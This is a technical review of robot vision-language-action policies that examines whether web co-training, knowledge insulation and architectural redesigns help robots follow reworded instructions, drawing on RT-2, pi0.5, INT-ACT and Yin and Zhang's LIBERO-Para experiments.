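In web co-training, one model learns from two kinds of example at once. A robot example has a camera image, an instruction and the movement the operator made. A web example has an internet picture with a caption, or with a question and its answer. Each training batch mixes the two kinds, and the same weights θ process both. If w is the share of robot examples, training minimizes

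$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)\big]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid v,q)\big]$$

The left term is behaviour cloning, which teaches the model movements from observation o, instruction ℓ and action a. The right term uses a web picture v, a question q and its answer y to keep the model from forgetting what it learned about words and pictures.

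The hope is that if a model treats "hob" and "stove" alike in its answers, it will also treat them alike in its movements. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because "hob" occurs only in the right term. The correct output there is text, so no example pairs "hob" with the movement that lights a stove.

It helps to split the policy in two. Let E be the pretrained part, which turns the image and the instruction into internal states z, and let G be the part that turns those states into a movement:

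$$z=E(o,\ell),\qquad a=G(z)$$

The robot data trains G only on the states that the canonical instructions produce. Web data can keep the states for "hob" close to those for "stove", but it can't teach G to ignore the remaining difference. If G depends on a feature that differs between the two words, the robot will fail on "hob" even though the model can explain what a hob is. In models that output actions as tokens, E and G share weights, so the split between them is only conceptual.

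### RT-2 and its ablation

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, made the approach well known. It divides each part of a movement into 256 steps, as OpenVLA does, and writes the movement as a string of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". One of its base models, PaLI-X, already had a token for every number up to 1,000. In the other, PaLM-E, the researchers overwrote the 256 least used tokens. Each robot example then has the same form as any question about a picture. The question is what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the string of numbers.

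The web examples came from the base models' original training data, which was mostly a set of about a billion images with text in 109 languages. The robot examples came from the RT-1 kitchen and made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

Brohan and colleagues trained PaLI-X in three ways to see what the web data contributed. Training from random weights gave very poor results, even for the smaller model with 5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on robot data alone worked better. Fine-tuning it on robot and web data together worked better still, at both 5 and 55 billion parameters. They think the mixture keeps the model from forgetting concepts it had already learned. Both fine-tuned versions started from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of including web data during fine-tuning.

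However, the tests in that comparison used new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. A new object brings a new noun into the instruction, so the robot may need the web data to connect the word with the thing. Renaming a familiar object is a different test, because the policy has already tied specific movements to the old name.

A separate set of trials comes closer to testing rewording. It includes commands in other languages, such as "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" (move the apple to the green cup), and others about symbols, sums and famous people. Averaged over all these commands, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1. But RT-1 has 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining, so the gap combines the effects of size, pretraining and co-training. The foreign-language commands are also grouped with color-matching tasks, and each was tested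 only five times.

Kirouane and colleagues' Greek experiment is a reason not to read much into those few commands. Their English-only policy scored at chance in Greek, although its frozen text component could handle Greek. RT-2's language weights, by contrast, kept training on robot and multilingual web data together. This might explain the different results, but the two systems also differ in many other ways.

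Brohan and colleagues report that web data taught the robot to use its existing movements in new situations but did not teach it any new movements.

### Shielding the language model

Later developers mixed in far more outside data. According to *π0.5* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, 97.6% of the examples in the model's first training phase came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, the job it was meant for. Those sources included other robots as well as the web. π0.5 lost less performance on LIBERO-Para than all but one of the seven configurations tested there. That is encouraging, but the policies differ in too many ways to attribute this result to web data.

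In the first phase of training, π0.5 outputs movements as tokens. The second phase adds an action expert because generating tokens is slow. A token-based version of π0 takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

The new expert starts from random weights, and in ordinary training its errors also adjust the language model that feeds it. Early in training, those adjustments come from a module that has learned nothing yet. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this damages the model's use of language. In one of their examples, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it grasped a piece of trash instead.

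#### How the insulation works

Their remedy trains both parts in a single stage, with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{j}M^{\ell}_{j}\log p_\theta(\hat\ell_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})+\alpha\,M^{\text{act}}\,\big\lVert\,\omega-a-f_\theta(a^{\tau})\big\rVert^2\Big],\qquad a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\omega$$

The left term trains the language model to predict the next token from the tokens x before it. These tokens are words in a web example, and in a robot example they include a compressed code for the movement. The right term trains the expert f to predict the difference between random noise ω and the recorded movement a, given a blend of the two in a proportion set by τ. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in a few steps. The masks M switch each term on or off, so a web example, which has no movement, trains only the language model.

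The insulation is a stop-gradient, which lets the expert read the language model's internal states but keeps the expert's errors from changing the language model. The language model still learns about movement because it is trained to predict the movement code. Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the language model, and that version scored 0% on folding shirts. They explain that training only on web data doesn't give a model the internal states that robot control requires.

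#### What the web data added

Driess and colleagues measured how often real robots reached for the object a person named. When putting items in a drawer in a room absent from training, the insulated policy followed instructions better than both π0 and the same design without the stop-gradient.

Several versions were also trained without the web data. The insulated policy became slightly worse at completing a table-clearing task, while instruction following fell much more in the version without the stop-gradient. Insulation and web data therefore partly substitute for each other, and a policy without insulation could follow instructions well if it had the web data. Web data mattered most when a mobile robot had to fetch objects that were not included in its training.

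Some of that web data trained the model to draw a box around a named object, and Driess and colleagues added pictures of indoor scenes and household items for this purpose. Such data is closer to movement than captions are because it links a word to a place in the picture. A policy that has learned to reach for places might use that link to find a hob, but the link wouldn't help it turn the knob.

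These tests measure sensitivity, since the robot has to choose differently when the person names a different object. None of them rephrases the same request. Each policy was run for ten episodes per task. According to the paper, the method is still far from perfect at following language, probably because correlations in the training data still let the model ignore the instruction at times.

Standard LIBERO scores also can't show whether training on web data carries word meaning into the robot's actions. On LIBERO-Goal, a policy built on a general model that had trained on web data and many robots scored 95.6%, and one without that earlier training scored 94.6%. Both were tested on canonical instructions they had practiced.

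#### Putting movements into words

In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tried to connect words and movements by describing the movements in ordinary language. They kept the insulation but had the language model predict plain sentences, such as "move forward 3 cm, rotate clockwise 35 degrees", instead of a movement code. A program writes these sentences from the recorded motion, so nobody has to label anything.

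Co-training the model to answer questions about how the robot moved between two images raised its success on two robots it had not trained on. This result isn't evidence about web data, because the added task uses the robot's own pictures. The tests also varied the robot's body and not the wording of the instructions. The method connects "left" and "forward" to motor commands, but it does nothing comparable for the names of objects, which cause most of the failures on LIBERO-Para.

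### Reaching for the right object and finishing the task

Fang and colleagues built INT-ACT to find out how much of a vision-language model's ability carries over to a robot policy. Three of its categories change the wording of the instruction. One replaces common verbs with rarer ones; another adds a negation, such as a "don't" about an irrelevant object; and the third replaces an object's name with a description, such as "a purple object" for an eggplant.

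They gave each attempt separate scores for reaching the right object, grasping it and completing the task. An attempt counts as reaching the object if the gripper comes within a small radius of it at any moment. They ran each task 72 times, with three random seeds for each of 24 layouts. The table gives rates in per cent before and after the change in wording.

| Policy | Rarer verbs: reached | Rarer verbs: completed | Appearance: reached | Appearance: completed | Negation: reached | Negation: completed |
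|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 100 → 52.1 | 39.6 → 29.2 | 100 → 70.8 | 43.8 → 39.6 | 100 → 71.9 | 22.9 → 22.9 |
| Magma | 96.5 → 90.6 | 29.2 → 27.1 | 98.0 → 91.7 | 35.1 → 25.0 | 96.6 → 79.2 | 27.7 → 14.2 |
| π0, BridgeData V2 as its only robot data | 100 → 99.3 | 68.1 → 58.0 | 100 → 99.0 | 79.9 → 61.5 | 91.4 → 79.9 | 63.2 → 39.2 |
| π0, released version trained further | 99.0 → 88.9 | 47.6 → 38.5 | 99.0 → 95.5 | 59.8 → 43.1 | 95.9 → 71.9 | 46.5 → 22.2 |
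| The same, with paraphrases | 98.6 → 98.6 | 56.6 → 45.1 | 98.6 → 90.6 | 70.5 → 41.3 | 96.9 → 78.1 | 55.2 → 33.0 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model lets the policy identify the task well, but that the policy is worse at carrying it out. The reaching scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because SIMPLER's scenes contain few objects and a robot can often reach the right one without using the noun in the instruction.

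The drops are more informative. With rarer verbs, the π0 in the third row still reached the right object almost every time and grasped it in 84.7% of attempts, against 87.2% before, but its task completion rate fell by 10.1 points. The scene and the required movement were unchanged, so the new wording seems to have disturbed the later part of the movement. Paraphrase training restored the reaching rate for rarer verbs, but completion still fell by 11.5 points.

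When Fang and colleagues added competing objects, the robots tried for the wrong object more often. With an orange near a carton of orange juice, every model made many attempts at the wrong object when asked for the juice. Wrong attempts also rose sharply when a toy rabbit was on the table and the instruction described the carrot as a rabbit's favorite vegetable. The increase was largest for the released π0 that they had trained further. A policy that chose objects by matching the words "orange" and "rabbit" would make the same mistakes.

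Missing vocabulary is an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues turned the instructions into simple questions about pictures and tested PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, on them. PaliGemma showed considerable understanding before any robot training.

#### Magma

Magma is the only policy in this group co-trained on vision-language data to keep its general abilities. Its completion fell 2.1 points with rarer verbs, the smallest loss in that category, and Fang and colleagues suggest that co-training may be the reason.

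The evidence for this is thin. Magma started from 29.2%, so it could lose fewer points than π0. The scores before the change match those of SIMPLER's four original tasks, which would mean 288 attempts per figure and a standard error of about 4 points for each drop. The gap between Magma's loss and the 9 to 11.5 points lost by the π0 versions is then less than two standard errors. Magma's reaching rate fell by 5.9 points, more than for two of the three π0 versions, and negation halved its completions. Fang and colleagues also trained the π0 versions themselves on BridgeData V2 but ran Magma as released. A fair test would compare Magma with a copy trained without the vision-language data.

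### Where the meaning goes missing

If PaliGemma understands the instruction but π0 has trouble following it, the problem arises somewhere between the two. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tried to find where. They worked mainly with VLA-Adapter, whose performance dropped the most among the seven configurations that Kim and colleagues tested. Its language model, Qwen, stays almost unchanged in training, and a separate network learns to produce the movements from Qwen's output.

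#### The retrieval measure

They first checked whether a reworded instruction still points the policy toward the right task. From one camera view in LIBERO-Goal, they recorded the movement the policy predicts under the paraphrase. They also recorded the ten movements it predicts from the same view under the ten canonical instructions. The test counts a hit if the paraphrase's movement lies closest to that of the correct task:

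$$\text{Retrieval@1}=\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\min_{j}D\big(a^{p}_{n},a^{c}_{n,j}\big)=y_n\Big]$$

Here a<sup>p</sup><sub>n</sub> is the movement under paraphrase n, a<sup>c</sup><sub>n,j</sub> is the movement under canonical instruction j, y<sub>n</sub> is the correct task and M is the number of test cases. D is the distance between two movements after subtracting the average movement and scaling both to the same length.

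VLA-Adapter scored 67.5%, a small policy called SmolVLA 51.6%, and π0.5 94.1%, where chance is 10%. Yin and Zhang take this as a sign that the policies keep the task's identity internally. But the measure compares final movements, so it can't show where in the network the task's identity is kept or lost. It does show that paraphrases usually change the movement without replacing it with another task's.

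#### Swapping one internal state

To find where a paraphrase changes the robot's predicted movement, one experiment ran a canonical instruction and its paraphrase side by side under identical conditions. Just before the last block of the movement network, it replaced the paraphrase's Qwen output with the one from the canonical run and left everything else unchanged. The swap removed 96.8% of the difference between the two predicted movements and raised success from 60% to 96%.

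The swap inserts the state from the canonical instruction, so the last block receives almost what it would have received if nobody had reworded the request. The result therefore shows which route the wording takes to the movement, but it can't show that the paraphrase's own state contained the task. Yin and Zhang claim more than this when they call the swap causal proof that the correct task survives in the language model.

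A less prominent experiment does better. It used eight of the ten tasks to estimate 32 directions in Qwen's output along which paraphrases consistently differ from canonical instructions, then erased those directions from the output for the other two tasks. The difference between movements fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while erasing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Successes in 20 simulated attempts rose from 11 to 18. Nothing from the canonical runs of the tested tasks entered the policy, so the paraphrase's state must have contained enough to identify the task. In the earlier notation, rewording shifts E's output in a way that has little to do with the task, and G responds to the shift.

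Part of the shift comes from the camera image. Qwen processes the words and the image together, so its output for the same sentence changes with the scene. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6% when Qwen received a fixed dummy image and the movement network still received the real one.

The diagnosis fits VLA-Adapter better than the others. Swapping the states at the best single layer recovered only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, so no single layer accounts for most of the harm caused by the wording in either model.

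#### The redesign

Yin and Zhang then changed how the policies process instructions. T5, a language model that reads only text, encodes the instruction and stays frozen. Qwen still receives the image, but its text input is always "perform the task", which doesn't identify the task. A new movement network learns from scratch to combine T5's output with the image and the robot's position. It trains only on LIBERO-Goal's ten canonical instructions, without paraphrases.

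In SmolVLA, T5's output enters earlier, where the model combines words with the picture. π0.5 receives T5's output in addition to its normal instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Version | Canonical instructions | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Original | 98.2 | 46.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added, Qwen still gets the instruction | 97.0 | 47.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | Redesigned | 98.0 | 70.9 |
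| SmolVLA | Original | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| SmolVLA | T5 added, original input kept | 76.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolVLA | Redesigned | 78.0 | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | Original | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| π0.5 | Redesigned | 91.0 | 75.6 |
| π0.5 | Redesigned, trained twice as long | 96.0 | 75.8 |

The 24-point gain for VLA-Adapter can't come only from better handling of restructured sentences. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that slightly more than half of LIBERO-Para's paraphrases rename the object. Even if the redesigned policy had succeeded on every paraphrase that keeps the name, it must have succeeded on more than 40% of the others, compared with 29.1% for the original. The policy can now follow some instructions with object names that the robot data never paired with a movement, though training added no new wordings.

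π0.5 gained two points in a single training run, and Kirouane and colleagues' repeated runs varied by far more. The redesigned π0.5 did well with its language model frozen, unlike the frozen version in LIBERO-Para and the frozen models that Driess and colleagues tried. Its language model had trained on a lot of robot data before it was frozen, which probably explains at least the contrast with Driess and colleagues' models.

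One control needs rerunning. Yin and Zhang report that the success rate stayed at exactly the original 46.82% both when they added parameters without a language model and when they used Qwen's vision-language model in place of T5. That means 1,916 successes in 4,092 attempts each time, and three differently built policies are very unlikely to get the same number.

They also built a small policy, ParaVLA, without a vision-language model. T5 reads the instruction, a separate network reads the images, and their outputs are combined only in the action expert. Its success rate was 92% on canonical instructions and 91% on paraphrases, which they describe as near-perfect robustness. Those paraphrases were ten hand-written sentences, most of which keep the objects' names. On the full LIBERO-Para set, ParaVLA scored 72.5%.

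A short trial on a real arm, with six tasks in one shared scene, gave broadly similar results. The original VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The redesigned version succeeded in 50% of attempts with canonical instructions and 40% with new wordings.

### Which tests reworded the instruction

| Experiment | What changed in the test | Same request in new words? | Isolates web co-training? |
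|---|---|---|---|
| Brohan and colleagues, ablation | Objects, backgrounds and surroundings | No | Yes |
| Brohan and colleagues, symbols and languages | Kinds of command | In a few foreign-language commands | No, RT-1 is also far smaller |
| Driess and colleagues | The object named, new objects and new rooms | No | Yes, with and without web data |
| Zha and colleagues | The robot's body | No | No, the added task uses robot images |
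| Fang and colleagues | Verbs, negation, appearance, objects and clutter | Yes | No, Magma differs in other ways |
| Yin and Zhang | Verbs, sentence form and object names | Yes | No, they changed the wiring |

Driess and colleagues trained versions of their model with and without web data. If each were then trained on LIBERO-Goal, they would be easy to test on Kim and colleagues' paraphrases. That would directly measure how web data affects a policy's handling of reworded instructions.

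### Better wiring or surface keys

Yin and Zhang's results support the view that pretraining supplies word meaning that a better architecture can use. Their redesigned VLA-Adapter was trained on only ten instructions paired with movements, so its ability to act on a new name for the stove came from T5's earlier training on text. Web data therefore influenced the robot's movements without co-training.

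The same experiments also support a more pessimistic view, in which the action network learns its own superficial cues for telling tasks apart, regardless of what the language model knows. When VLA-Adapter received T5's output alongside Qwen's, success on paraphrases hardly changed. Both sources identified the ten tasks perfectly during training, so the loss did not favor the one that handles rewording better, and the action network came to depend on Qwen. When Yin and Zhang gave Qwen another task's instruction and T5 the right one, success fell from 47.3% to 5.1%. When they gave T5 the wrong instruction instead, it fell only to 44.0%.

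The two views are compatible. The movement network learns keys either way, and what matters is whether sentences with the same meaning produce nearly the same key. The redesign worked for VLA-Adapter by removing the poor key. Web co-training is limited because it can improve the states that the network reads but doesn't determine which features of those states the network uses. Insulation has a similar limit, because it protects only the language model.

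π0.5 seems to have a good key already. With the wrong sentence in its own language model, the redesigned version fell to 2.9%, and with the wrong sentence in T5 it stayed at 74.0%. Its own language route therefore does nearly all the work, and it handles most of LIBERO-Para. Its developers trained it on web data and on many robots, and these experiments can't separate the contribution of each.

Even the best of these policies lose about 15 to 20 points or more when the wording changes, so none reliably connects a reworded instruction to the right task. The wrong-instruction tests used only instructions for the ten trained tasks, so a network that matches every sentence to the nearest of ten meanings would pass them.
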